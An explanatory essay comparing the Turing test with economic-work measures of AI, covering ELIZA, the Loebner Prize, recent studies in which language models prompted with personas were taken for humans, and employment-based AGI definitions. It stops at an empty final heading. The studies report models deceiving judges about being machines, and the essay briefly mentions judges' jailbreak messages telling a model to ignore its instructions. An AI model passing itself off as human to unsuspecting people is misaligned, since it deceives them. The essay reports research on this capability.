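# Measuring AI by economic work instead of the Turing test

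## Turing's imitation game and the terms needed to judge a test of AI

The Turing test is a test of machine intelligence in which a judge converses by text and must tell a machine from a human. The English mathematician Alan Turing described it in 1950 as the "imitation game", and for decades it was the best-known proposal for recognising an intelligent computer. AI developers and forecasters now more often ask about economic task performance, meaning how well an AI system does work that people normally do for pay. They compare its output with that of professionals, give it freelance projects, put it in charge of simulated businesses and look for its effects in economic data. These newer measures also have faults, and critics had already found versions of several of them in Turing's game and in the contests that grew out of it.

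### The game and the question it replaced

Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" but dropped it within a paragraph. He thought that answering it from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would amount to taking a survey like a Gallup poll, which he considered absurd, so he replaced the question with a party game.

An interrogator questions a man and a woman who are out of sight and known only as X and Y, then must say which is the man and which is the woman. The answers arrive by teleprinter so that the interrogator can't judge by voice. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. Asked about his hair, he might claim that it is shingled, with strands about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing thought that truthful answers were probably her best strategy, but insisting that she is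 the woman doesn't help, because the man can type the same thing.

Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. To meet the standard in this first version, the machine has to mislead interrogators about as often as a man does when he poses as a woman. Later in the paper, Turing has a man play the woman's part. The form most people now know is simpler, with one human, one machine, and a judge who must say which is which.

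Turing liked the format because typed text separates intellectual from physical abilities, and because questions and answers can cover almost any subject. He saw no reason to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions. In his sample exchange, the witness declines to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, solves a chess problem by finding mate in 15 seconds, and takes half a minute to add 34957 and 70764, answering 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he later considers the objection that a machine's accuracy would give it away, and replies that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make mistakes to confuse the interrogator.

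The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that nobody can check what goes on inside other people either, and that we rely on the polite convention that everyone thinks. He likened his game to an oral examination, in which an examiner questions a student to find out whether they understand a subject or have learnt it "parrot fashion".

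Witnesses in the imitation game may brag as much as they like, but "the interrogator cannot demand practical demonstrations". A machine could therefore do well by talking sensibly about bridges without ever producing a usable drawing of one, whereas an employer would want the drawing.

### The forecast for the year 2000

The same paper contains a forecast that people often mistake for the test. Turing believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (some 125 megabytes) would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. A machine would meet this forecast if interrogators misidentified it in three games out of ten, but if it were indistinguishable from a person, they would be guessing and would misidentify it in about five.

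The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* distinguishes the test from Turing's forecast. It treats the percentage, the five minutes and the number of exchanges as adjustable settings that Turing fixed only for the forecast, so the test could be sound even if he was wrong about the date. Elsewhere he was more cautious, predicting that a machine would need at least 100 years to pass an unrestricted version. The distinction matters in practice. In 2014 some people announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test because it had fooled 33% of the judges at one event. That rate meets the forecast's threshold, but the trial was far too small to show how an average interrogator would fare.

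Programs were nowhere near fulfilling Turing's prediction by the date he gave. In *'Chatterbots' Fail to Fool the Judges*, de Aenlle (2001) reported on an October 2001 contest at London's Science Museum and found computer conversation still far from human conversation.

### ELIZA, the Loebner Prize and the uses of a good excuse

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes the program that did most to shape opinion about the Turing test, although the program was never entered in one. Developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it held typed conversations by rearranging the user's words. It scanned each sentence for keywords, picked the highest-ranked one, split the sentence according to a template and reassembled the pieces in a new order. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could keep the words after "you", swap the pronouns and print "What makes you think I hate you". When it found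 no keyword, it printed a stock remark, such as a request to go on.

Weizenbaum's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, a role he chose because a therapist can act as if he knows almost nothing about the world. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes the therapist has a reason for asking, and that assumption makes the reply seem intelligent.

Some users of Weizenbaum's program ELIZA were very hard to convince that they were not typing to a human, which he called "a striking form of Turing's test". But he wrote that the crucial test of understanding is whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what he is told, and that keeping a conversation going does not show this. ELIZA discarded nearly everything users typed. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for studying how people read meaning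 into a machine's output, and that its fame as a chatbot (a program that makes conversation) was an accident.

The first attempt to run Turing's game as a public competition took place on November 8, 1991, at the Computer Museum in Boston. Hugh Loebner, a theatre equipment manufacturer, had founded a prize on the condition that a contest be held every year and an award given at each one. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) gives a referee's account. Six programs took part. The ten judges were recruited through a newspaper advertisement and had no special knowledge of computer science. Because the organisers knew that no program could withstand open questioning, they limited each conversation to a single topic and forbade the judges to use "trickery or guile". Equipment trouble cut the human players from four to two and each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about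 seven.

Each judge ranked the players from least to most human and marked where the computers ended and the people began. The two humans ranked highest on average. But five of the ten judges took the best program for a human, and three took a woman who talked about Shakespeare for a computer. At least one of those three did so because they thought no human would know so much about him.

The declared topic of Joseph Weintraub's winning entry was "whimsical conversation". Much of its output was nonsense, but people expect some nonsense in whimsical conversation, so its failures looked intentional. Shieber traces this technique back to PARRY, a program by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby that simulated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists did no better than chance at telling its transcripts from those of real patients, since paranoid patients also give unresponsive answers. ELIZA's role as a therapist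 excused its weaknesses in a similar way. When Shieber asked Weintraub how he would unmask his own program, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it word for word later, a test the rules did not allow.

Shieber thought Weintraub had found a loophole and deserved to win. He objected to the contest itself, which rewarded "cheap tricks" such as parrying questions and inserting random typing errors. He compared it to an imaginary prize for human-powered flight in Leonardo da Vinci's day, awarded every year for the greatest height. A man with springs on his shoes wins the first round, and everyone then builds bigger springs, because nobody can invent the wing in twelve months. Weintraub's program won again in 1992. Daniel Dennett, the philosopher who chaired the prize committee, called the contest a "truncated, dumbed down version" of the Turing test in his foreword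 to Epstein's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008).

### Too easy and too hard

Jones and Bergen (2025) note in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that critics have long argued the test may be too easy, because human judges are fallible, or too hard, because the machine must deceive while the human only has to be honest.

The usual evidence that the test is too easy, ELIZA and the 1991 result, is weaker than it looks. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Turing's interrogator knows that one of the two players is a machine and is trying to find out which, and a fair result would need many such sessions. ELIZA's users had not been told to pick out a machine from two players. The Loebner judges were trying to identify machines, but the rules kept them from asking their best questions. A good part of this complaint is therefore about how well the test is run: how skilled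 the judges are, how long they have, and what they may ask.

The philosopher Ned Block raised an objection that better judging would not answer. He described a machine that merely looks up a stored reply for every possible course of a conversation. It would pass the test, but Block thought it plainly had no intelligence. The standard reply is that nobody could build it. By one calculation, the table for a conversation of just 50 exchanges would need about 10²²²⁷⁸ entries, far more than the observable universe could hold. Block's argument still shows that passing does not logically guarantee intelligence, but passing can be good evidence of it.

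Turing himself raised the opposite complaint, that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is so different from human thinking that it fails the game. A man pretending to be a machine would likewise fail, because his arithmetic would be slow and inaccurate. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can play the game well. Failing is therefore no reason to deny that a machine is intelligent, though passing is a reason to credit it with intelligence.

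This seems a fair answer to a philosopher. It is much less useful to an engineer who takes the test as a goal, because a good share of the work then goes into disguising the machine with delayed replies, deliberate errors and feigned ignorance. In the extreme case, a machine that refused on moral grounds to lie would fail however intelligent it was, because the judge could simply ask "Are you a machine?" The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* lists two further objections that bear on the test as a goal, that it is too narrow and that it is all-or-nothing.

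### Capability, propensity and what a score is a score of

The machine that will not lie illustrates a distinction that applies to every test of AI, between a system's capability, which is what it can do when someone sets it up to do its best, and its propensity, which is what it tends to do when it has several options. A learner who passes her driving test has shown that she can keep to the speed limit, but the examiner has not seen what she does on an empty road at night. Turing's game mixes the two, since a machine needs both the ability to converse like a person and a readiness to deceive. Scores also depend on how the system is set up. Jones and Bergen roughly doubled the rate at which judges took GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, for the human just by telling the model what sort of person to play. A low score may therefore mean that a system lacks an ability, or only that the testers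 did not bring it out.

A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. An eye test given to someone who has memorised the chart, for example, measures memory instead of eyesight. The 1991 contest was meant to test machine intelligence, but its construct validity was poor because a program could do well by choosing a topic on which nobody can be wrong.

Most measurement in AI now relies on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored in a fixed way, that people use to compare different systems. Jones and Bergen argue that most current benchmarks are narrow and do not change, so a high score may reflect memorised answers or shortcuts. They see an advantage in the Turing test, because a human interrogator can follow up wherever an answer looks weak.

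The last two terms, agent and scaffold, describe what is taking the test. An agent is an AI model that acts in steps, using tools such as a browser, files or programs. Where a plain chatbot would explain how to book a train ticket, an agent opens the railway's website, compares the fares and fills in the form. The scaffold is the software, tools and instructions that turn the model into an agent. For the train booking, it would include the connection to the browser, the program that passes each new page to the model, and perhaps an instruction to stop before paying. The same model may book the ticket with one scaffold and get stuck on the calendar with another, so an agent's score measures the model and scaffold together.

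Developers who wanted to know how useful their systems were had reasons to look beyond Turing's game. The judge decides only whether a player is human or machine, and a machine does well by disguising itself as human, which no customer would pay for. The game also rules out the practical demonstration that would show whether a system can do a job. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson later proposed testing that ability instead.

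## Being taken for a human in conversation

Large language models, which learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it, now do well at the Turing test, the game Nilsson wanted to replace. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, describe games in which judges picked one model as the human more often than they picked the actual human. The result is solid but weak evidence about intelligence.

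### Five minutes with two strangers

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw two chat windows side by side, one connected to another participant and one to a machine, and had five minutes to message both before deciding which was human. The machines replied after a short delay so that their speed wouldn't reveal which one was the machine, and the judges got no feedback between rounds. Participants played 1,023 games in all, and a typical game had eight messages.

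Three of the four machines were language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and the older GPT-4o, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. Each had a prompt (a written instruction) to take part in a Turing test and convince the judge that it was human. The prompt also included recent news and details of the game. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also had a persona to play, a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. The fourth machine was ELIZA, the program from the 1960s, which served as a check on the judges. If they couldn't spot ELIZA either, their failure to spot GPT-4.5 would not be evidence of its skill.

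The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Students | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The students were better judges throughout, perhaps because they could ask a supposed fellow student about the latest slang or where to get lunch on campus. They still chose GPT-4.5 with its persona over a real fellow student in more than two-thirds of games.

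Jones and Bergen first released these results in March 2025, and an obvious objection was that five minutes is too short. They later ran 396 more games with Prolific participants, each lasting 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. LLaMa had reached 65% with Prolific judges in the five-minute games, so the extra time may have helped judges a little, but not enough to identify the human reliably.

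Older models had done far worse. Jones and Bergen cite three-player trials in which judges correctly identified the machine more than 90% of the time. In one of these, which used GPT-4 Turbo and set no time limit, only one participant mistook the model for the human. It is unclear from this trial whether the older model or the unlimited time explains the result. Jones and Bergen suggest testing a recent model in games of an hour or more, which would help settle this.

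### One witness or two

Many experimenters use a simpler game in which the judge talks to a single witness and says whether it is a human or a machine. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) defends this design because it is easier to run and its result doesn't depend on how human a second witness seems. But the judge has nobody to compare the witness with and doesn't know how many machines to expect, so a judge can call every witness human and be fooled by every machine.

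The largest experiment of this kind was an online game by the Israeli company AI21 Labs. Jannai, Meron and colleagues (2023) report in *Human or Not?* that over 1.5 million people played it in a month. Chats lasted two minutes, and players had 20 seconds to write each message, with a limit of 100 characters, so each side could send four or five messages. The bots had names, jobs and moods, made spelling mistakes, and could refer to the local weather and news. Some left the chat when a player was offensive.

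Players guessed correctly in 68% of games overall, but in only 60% of the games against bots, where pure guessing would give 50%. They judged their partner to be human in 73% of games with humans and 40% of games with bots. This 33-point gap means that players as a group could tell the difference to some extent, even in two minutes. Some people also pretended to be bots, which probably made the gap smaller.

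### What counts as a pass

A judge who can't tell the two witnesses apart will be right about half the time. Jones and Bergen therefore count a machine as passing if judges pick it as the human at a rate not significantly below 50%, which is compatible with guessing. Under this rule, a machine can pass because the experimenters collected too little data to show that judges pick it less than half the time.

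Under this rule, whether a model passes can depend on how many games are played. Prolific judges picked GPT-4.5 without its persona as the human in 32 of 76 games, or 42%. Judges who were guessing would produce a rate that low about 9% of the time, which is too often to rule guessing out, so the model passed. With the same rate over 400 games, that probability would have been less than one in a thousand, and the model would have failed. Careless judges also push every machine's rate towards 50%. But judges in both groups picked ELIZA significantly less than half the time, so they were paying enough attention to notice a poor imitation.

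A rate significantly above 50% is much stronger evidence, because a small sample or lazy guessing is unlikely to produce one. GPT-4.5 with its persona achieved this in both groups, while LLaMa did so only with the Prolific judges. But a machine that judges pick as the human 73% of the time isn't strictly indistinguishable from a person, because anyone who reversed the judges' answers would find the real human 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem to a stranger, and that a judge compares each witness with their own idea of a human. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

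*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) defines passing more exactly. An imitator passes if the judge's chance of a correct answer is at most 1/2 + ε, where ε is a small margin. If experimenters fix ε beforehand, they can play enough games to show that the judge's accuracy is below this threshold. That is better evidence than failing to show that accuracy is above chance. The definition also specifies the judge, because the same imitation may fool one judge and not another.

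*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Personal Imitation Game, in which a machine must pass for a particular person to judges who know that person. The researchers built a system to imitate the paper's lead author, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a personality test, a short autobiography and about 434,000 messages between him and his contacts. In ten rounds, a friend chatted with the system and with another friend imitating the author, then had to say which was really him. Seven of the ten chose the system. In another 20 rounds, the system played against the author himself, and 13 judges correctly chose the author.

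Neither result differs significantly from chance. A fair coin tossed ten times splits at least as unevenly as seven to three about a third of the time. The second result comes from 20 rounds, too few to rule out either that the system passed as the author or that his friends could tell it from him. Wellyanto and colleagues draw neither conclusion, and they point out that imitating a man better than his friends can, beating the man himself, and being indistinguishable from him are separate achievements.

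The friends' comments are more informative than the score. They noticed that the system used too many emojis and repeated the author's catchphrases. One judge called the other players incompetent and grew suspicious when the supposed author didn't object, because the real one would have.

### What the judges asked

Turing imagined an interrogator who asks for poetry, arithmetic and chess. But Jones and Bergen's judges made small talk in 61% of games, asking witnesses about their day or their jobs. In half of the games, they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

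Judges did worst when they asked about the weather or about human experiences such as being in love, which people have often described in the text that models learn from. They did best when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override a model's instructions (for instance, by telling it to ignore all earlier ones). But these tactics were rare, and the people who used them may have been better judges anyway.

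AI21's players had similar trouble. Many treated spelling mistakes as a sign of humanity, but the bots made them on purpose. In 26,000 chats with bots where players remarked on spelling, they identified the bot only 55% of the time, slightly less often than usual. Questions about personal relationships made almost no difference. Players did better in conversations about geopolitical conflicts, identifying the bot 68% of the time, possibly because the bots' prompts lacked up-to-date information.

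Jones and Bergen's judges most often explained their verdicts by citing the witness's writing style or the flow of the conversation. One of the more reliable reasons they gave for judging a witness human was that the witness didn't know something. A machine that shows all it knows is at a disadvantage with a judge who reasons this way.

### From passing to intelligence

Turing suggested that if people can't tell a machine from a human, they have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent. Judges who talked with GPT-4.5 and a person couldn't pick out the human. Concluding from this that GPT-4.5 is intelligent also requires assuming that the two conversations didn't differ in any way that matters, and that anything that converses like an intelligent person is intelligent.

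AI can be taken for a human in conversation, at least when GPT-4.5 is given a suitable persona, the judges have no special training, and the conversation lasts a few minutes.

Even when human judges can't tell an AI from a person, other judges may be able to. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) gave 557 pairs of Jones and Bergen's transcripts to automatic judges. GPTZero, a commercial program that detects AI text from its statistical patterns, found the human in 89% of pairs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 78%, and the original human judges in 55%. Claude's accuracy fell from 96% to 59% when the AI had been given a persona, while GPTZero's hardly changed. But GPTZero did little better than chance on ELIZA, which Claude recognised every time. The programs had an advantage over the human judges, since they came out after the models they were judging and may have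 been trained on similar text.

A judge can fail to tell a model from a person because the text contains no clues or because the judge misses them. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, separated these explanations in experiments with more than 3,800 people. Each judge read two written answers to a question about a short story, one by a person and one by a model, and said which was which. A simple statistical model using features such as length, punctuation and typing errors could separate human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5's with about 93%. People did better than chance against both models but worse against GPT-5, missing clues that were mostly still in the text.

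These clues don't show that the machine was less intelligent, since comma use doesn't measure intelligence. Judges who spend five minutes on small talk could also easily miss a real difference in intelligence, which is a more serious problem for the argument. A measure of intelligence should separate GPT-4o from ELIZA, which can't solve a simple problem, by a wide margin. Yet in the table above, GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA. Some judges even chose ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

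The persona creates a similar difficulty. Having GPT-4.5 play a character who used slang doubled the rate at which it was taken for a human, but didn't make it more intelligent. Jones and Bergen argue that needing a persona doesn't cancel the pass, since every AI system needs some kind of instructions and developers could train the same behaviour into the model. That seems right if the question is whether the model can pass for a human, but a score that depends this much on a persona is a poor guide to intelligence.

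Jones and Bergen also doubt that simple tricks could explain the whole result, because to reach 50% a machine has to seem more human than half of the people it competes with. That makes success hard, but the machine is still competing to seem human. They are inclined to read the test as a measure of "humanlikeness", and say that in 1950 intelligence may have looked like the main obstacle to seeming human.

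The last assumption is that whatever converses like an intelligent person is intelligent. Block's machine, which takes its replies from a stored table, is a proposed counterexample. In practice, the narrowness of the conversations is a bigger worry. Good answers to a long examination on the varied subjects Turing had in mind would be strong evidence of intelligence, much stronger than eight messages about someone's weekend.

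### Standing in for a person

The Turing test is a good measure of whether a machine can replace a person in a conversation without anyone noticing. Jones and Bergen call this substitutability, and think such systems could quietly take over parts of jobs that consist of brief exchanges. But a company that replaces its telephone clerks with software may be happy to say so, and its customers may not mind. They need the software to solve their problem, such as finding a missing parcel, which the test does not measure.

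Deception, by contrast, depends on going unnoticed. A swindler who poses as a lonely stranger only needs to be believed, and the victim, unlike a judge in an experiment, isn't looking for a machine. Wellyanto and colleagues didn't tell their participants beforehand that an AI would be playing. When they asked at the end whether any player might have been an AI, 14 of the 20 had suspected nothing. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones advises people to be much less confident that strangers they meet online are human.

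Experience with chatbots is of limited help in spotting them. It made no consistent difference to accuracy in Jones and Bergen's games, though Zhao and colleagues found that frequent users were better at picking out GPT-5's answers. Speech may be harder to fake than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people judging spoken dialogues were right 73% of the time, while AI models judging them averaged 45%. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues put 17 people and 19 models into chat rooms of four and asked everyone to name the humans. Some of the models still passed for people.

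All of these scores measure capability. The experimenters told the models to pass for human, so a high score shows that a model can deceive people when asked, but not whether it would do so without being asked.

The Turing test has an advantage over most benchmarks because the judge can ask about anything and follow up on a weak answer. Developers who abandon the test also give up this advantage. Jones and Bergen's judges made little use of this freedom, but that was their own fault.

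This kind of interrogation doesn't require a human target. Mitropolsky and colleagues had nine language models take turns imitating one another and detecting the imitations. The judging models asked about science, mathematics and logic more often than human judges do in ordinary Turing tests. The resulting scores ranked the models in roughly the same order as standard benchmarks do, although the experimenters wrote no test questions.

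## Being able to do paid work as the definition of human-level AI

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which a machine passes if it can do the jobs people ordinarily do for pay. Because there are thousands of jobs, anyone who runs the test must decide how much each one counts.

### Nilsson's employment test

In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, Nilsson proposed measuring progress by "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines", in a passage reprinted by the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank. He gave a sample of 22 jobs from a list called America's Job Bank, including paralegal, computer programmer, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. A system that could do every desk job in the country would therefore still fall short, as Nilsson intended.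 In a later article, *The Future of Work*, he described the goal of "strong AI" as automating every task people can do, physical as well as cognitive.

Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult, and his answer was that humans do all of those jobs. But no one person does them all, and *What is AGI?*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, acknowledges that this makes the test a bit unfair to the machine. It adds that many unusually skilled people could probably pass the exams for nearly every job if they had a lifetime to train for each. So "human-level" in Nilsson's sense means the level of a whole workforce, which is much higher than that of any worker in it.

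Nilsson first asked for machines that perform the jobs, but later in the same article he asked only that we show we could automate them, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. *Beyond the Turing Test*, an essay that also proposes employability as the standard, points out that people may keep a job long after a machine could do it. The law may require a licensed person, the employer may be slow or distrustful, or the work may be one part of a larger job that still needs somebody. If we counted displaced workers, we would therefore recognize a capable machine years late, which is another good reason for Nilsson's change.

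The fraction of jobs also doesn't measure whether a system learnt those jobs or was built specially for them, a distinction Nilsson cared about. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) adopts his goal and quotes his abstract, where he argues against building special-purpose systems and for "educable systems that can learn and be taught" any of the thousands of jobs people do. A thousand separate programs, each built for one job, could score as well on his measure as a single system that had learnt the same thousand jobs.

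### Three later versions

The best-known successor is in OpenAI's charter, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web covered the new charter in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). OpenAI's standard is higher for each job, since Nilsson asked only for acceptable work, but it applies to "most" work instead of all of it. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) notes that OpenAI's definition strongly resembles Nilsson's proposal and that, unlike many other definitions of AGI, it doesn't explicitly require generality.

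OpenAI didn't specify in the charter how to work out what "most" means or who should decide. This matters because the company promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it if that rival comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival succeeds within two years, which nobody can estimate without knowing what counts as success. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restated the company's mission to make AGI benefit everyone, without defining AGI.

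In the podcast transcript *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described a more specific test, the "economic Turing test", which he said he had not invented. An employer contracts an agent for one to three months to do a particular job. If the employer then decides to hire it, and it turns out to be a machine, it has passed for that job. To extend the test to the whole economy, Mann would take a basket of jobs, much as statisticians use a basket of goods to measure inflation, and weight them by money. He would speak of "transformative AI" once agents pass for about 50% of the total. He said the exact threshold matters little. Beyond some such level, he would expect massive effects on output and employment, though institutions would be slow to change.

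Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). The candidate, human or machine, gets a computer with a browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work and reveals nothing about it in advance. For example, the candidate might train as a call centre operator and then take calls, getting feedback along the way. A machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

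| Criterion | Unit | Judge | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test | Jobs | Not specified | Acceptable work; progress is the fraction of jobs |
| OpenAI's charter | "Economically valuable work" | Not specified | Better than humans at most of it |
| Economic Turing test | Jobs, weighted by money | An employer, after one to three months | A decision to hire, for about half the total |
| Turing-AGI Test | Work tasks set by the judge | A judge, after several days | As good as a skilled human |

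Other proposals use profit as the measure. Suleyman, for example, proposes testing whether an AI can earn $1 million (*My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*).

Whether a test counts tasks or jobs can decide its result. Nilsson wrote of automating most tasks in his abstract, but his test counts jobs. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) describes a 2018 study of 950 occupations, in which he and two colleagues judged that machine learning could do at least some of the tasks in most occupations but could not do all of the tasks in any. By those judgments, the AI of 2018 would have scored zero on a test that counts whole jobs, even though it could do a fair number of tasks.

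### The employer as judge

Mann's employer learns only afterwards that the worker was a machine. This secrecy keeps employers from acting on a prejudice against machines. It also leads them to expect to pay a human wage, so the decision to hire reflects the quality of the work and not just its low price. But it brings back the disguise from Turing's game, which Nilsson's test had made unnecessary. An agent that answered 400 emails in a minute would reveal that it was a machine, so it would have to work more slowly. A simple remedy is to tell employers that the candidate may be a machine and ask whether they would hire it at the usual salary.

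A long trial on the job is a better test than an exam. The MIRI essay suggests giving machines vocational exams, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial driver's licence. In a text for the OECD, the computer scientist Ernest Davis warns that such exams don't test abilities that all human candidates are assumed to have. A law exam doesn't check whether the candidate will remember tomorrow what a client said today, because any person who can pass it will. An examiner can't assume this of a machine, but three months in the job would reveal such gaps.

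The drawback is that a model might have a successor before its trial is over, since Mann said in the same interview that new models now come out every one to three months. Ng's test, which lasts a few days, is a compromise. Like Jones and Bergen, he prefers a judge who can ask for anything to a fixed benchmark. But passing his test as a call centre operator only shows that a machine can do that kind of work. Ng thinks a reasonable definition of AGI is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and he doesn't say how many jobs a machine would have to do to show that. If he tested a long list of jobs, he too would have to decide how much weight to give each one.

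### Counting occupations, workers or wages

Suppose an economy has 200 workers: 100 clerks earning $40,000 a year, 20 analysts earning $150,000 and 80 nurses earning $75,000. Together, the clerks earn $4 million, the analysts $3 million and the nurses $6 million, for a total wage bill of $13 million. The table shows how much of this economy a system covers if it can do only the jobs in the first column.

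| Jobs the system can do | Share of occupations | Share of workers | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 33% | 50% | 31% |
| Analyst | 33% | 10% | 23% |
| Nurse | 33% | 40% | 46% |
| Clerk and analyst | 67% | 60% | 54% |

The maker of the clerical system could truthfully advertise that it does the jobs of half the workforce, even though those jobs make up less than a third of the work by value. Analysts are a tenth of the workers but earn nearly a quarter of the wages, because each earns as much as 3.75 clerks. No system that does only one job reaches Mann's 50%, but a system that does both desk jobs does, even though it can't do the job on which this economy spends the most.

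Which column to use depends on what one wants to know. A labour ministry planning retraining needs the number of workers. The share of wages is a rough guide to how much employers could save, and probably the most natural reading of "economically valuable". The share of occupations is closest to Nilsson's fraction and the best guide to versatility, because a very common job counts no more than a rare one. But it depends on how finely the statistics office divides up the work. If the office splits nurses into ward nurses and theatre nurses, the clerical system drops from 33% of occupations to 25% without any change in what it can do.

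### When automated work gets cheap

Wage weights depend on prices, and automation changes prices. Suppose software replaces the clerks and costs a tenth as much. Spending on clerical work falls from $4 million to $400,000, and its share of all spending drops from 31% to 4%. To keep spending on clerical work at its old level, customers would have to buy ten times as much of it.

An occupation's weight, if based on total pay, can also stay almost the same while many of its workers leave. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares occupations that looked equally likely to be replaced by computers 40 years ago. Accounting clerks became more specialised, and their wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%. Together, these changes imply that their total pay fell by only about 5%.

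"Most economically valuable work" could refer to the economy before AI or the economy after it. ParrotRobot (2025), in the LessWrong forum thread *ParrotRobot's Shortform*, argues for the economy after it. More than half of the people in England used to work in agriculture, and machines have since taken over much of what they did, yet it would be odd to say that farm machines do most of the economically valuable work. On this view, AI qualifies only if it does more than half of the work that is still valuable once the economy has adjusted. Another commenter, robo, replied that this would hide the change people want to know about. If someone in 1800 could ask what share of the 2025 economy goes to mechanised farming, they would learn that it is tiny. The share for top hats is also tiny, so they might conclude that neither would matter much. ParrotRobot answered that if tasks are weighted by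 their value today, fifty years of ordinary software could automate half of them without anyone feeling that AGI had arrived.

Today's weights are the only practical choice for comparing one model with the next, since nobody knows future prices. Mann's basket would need updating, like the basket used to measure inflation, which statisticians revise when people stop buying goods such as video recorders. But ParrotRobot's standard is the right one for deciding whether human workers still have an economic role.

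Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, doubts that any machine could ever meet such a definition. He argues that work becomes less valuable once machines take it over, and that people move on to new work nobody could have imagined. Nobody a thousand years ago would have predicted management consultants or rheumatologists, for example. He finds it preposterous to claim that a technology would beat us at whatever work we invent in response to it. He also points out that a language model sent back to the distant past, with a computer and a big battery, would be of little economic use because it couldn't milk a cow. An economic definition of AGI therefore depends on the time and culture.

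The last point seems right, and anyone who publishes such a score should state which year's economy it refers to. The prediction is less secure, because it assumes that only people will learn new trades. Nilsson's educable system would learn them too, and if it did so as fast and as cheaply as people do, inventing new work would not help people for long. Ng's judges would be free to test this directly by giving a system a job that did not exist when its developers trained it.

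### Work without a wage

If one of the 80 nurses resigns to look after her father, she may do much the same work as before, but the wage bill falls by $75,000 and her work no longer counts towards any score weighted by wages. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) makes the general point, which it credits to an earlier paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, that defining AGI by economically valuable work assumes other work is less valuable, which is a value judgement.

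Public goods are a problem even when the worker is paid. A food inspector's pay depends on the council's budget and on what it takes to recruit her, and has little to do with how many people she saves from food poisoning. Those people don't pay her individually, and most never learn that she helped them. A tester could value each hour of unpaid care at a paid carer's wage, but the value of the inspector's work has no such easy substitute. A wage-weighted score will still count her work as worth half that of an analyst who earns twice as much.

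### Replacing people or helping them

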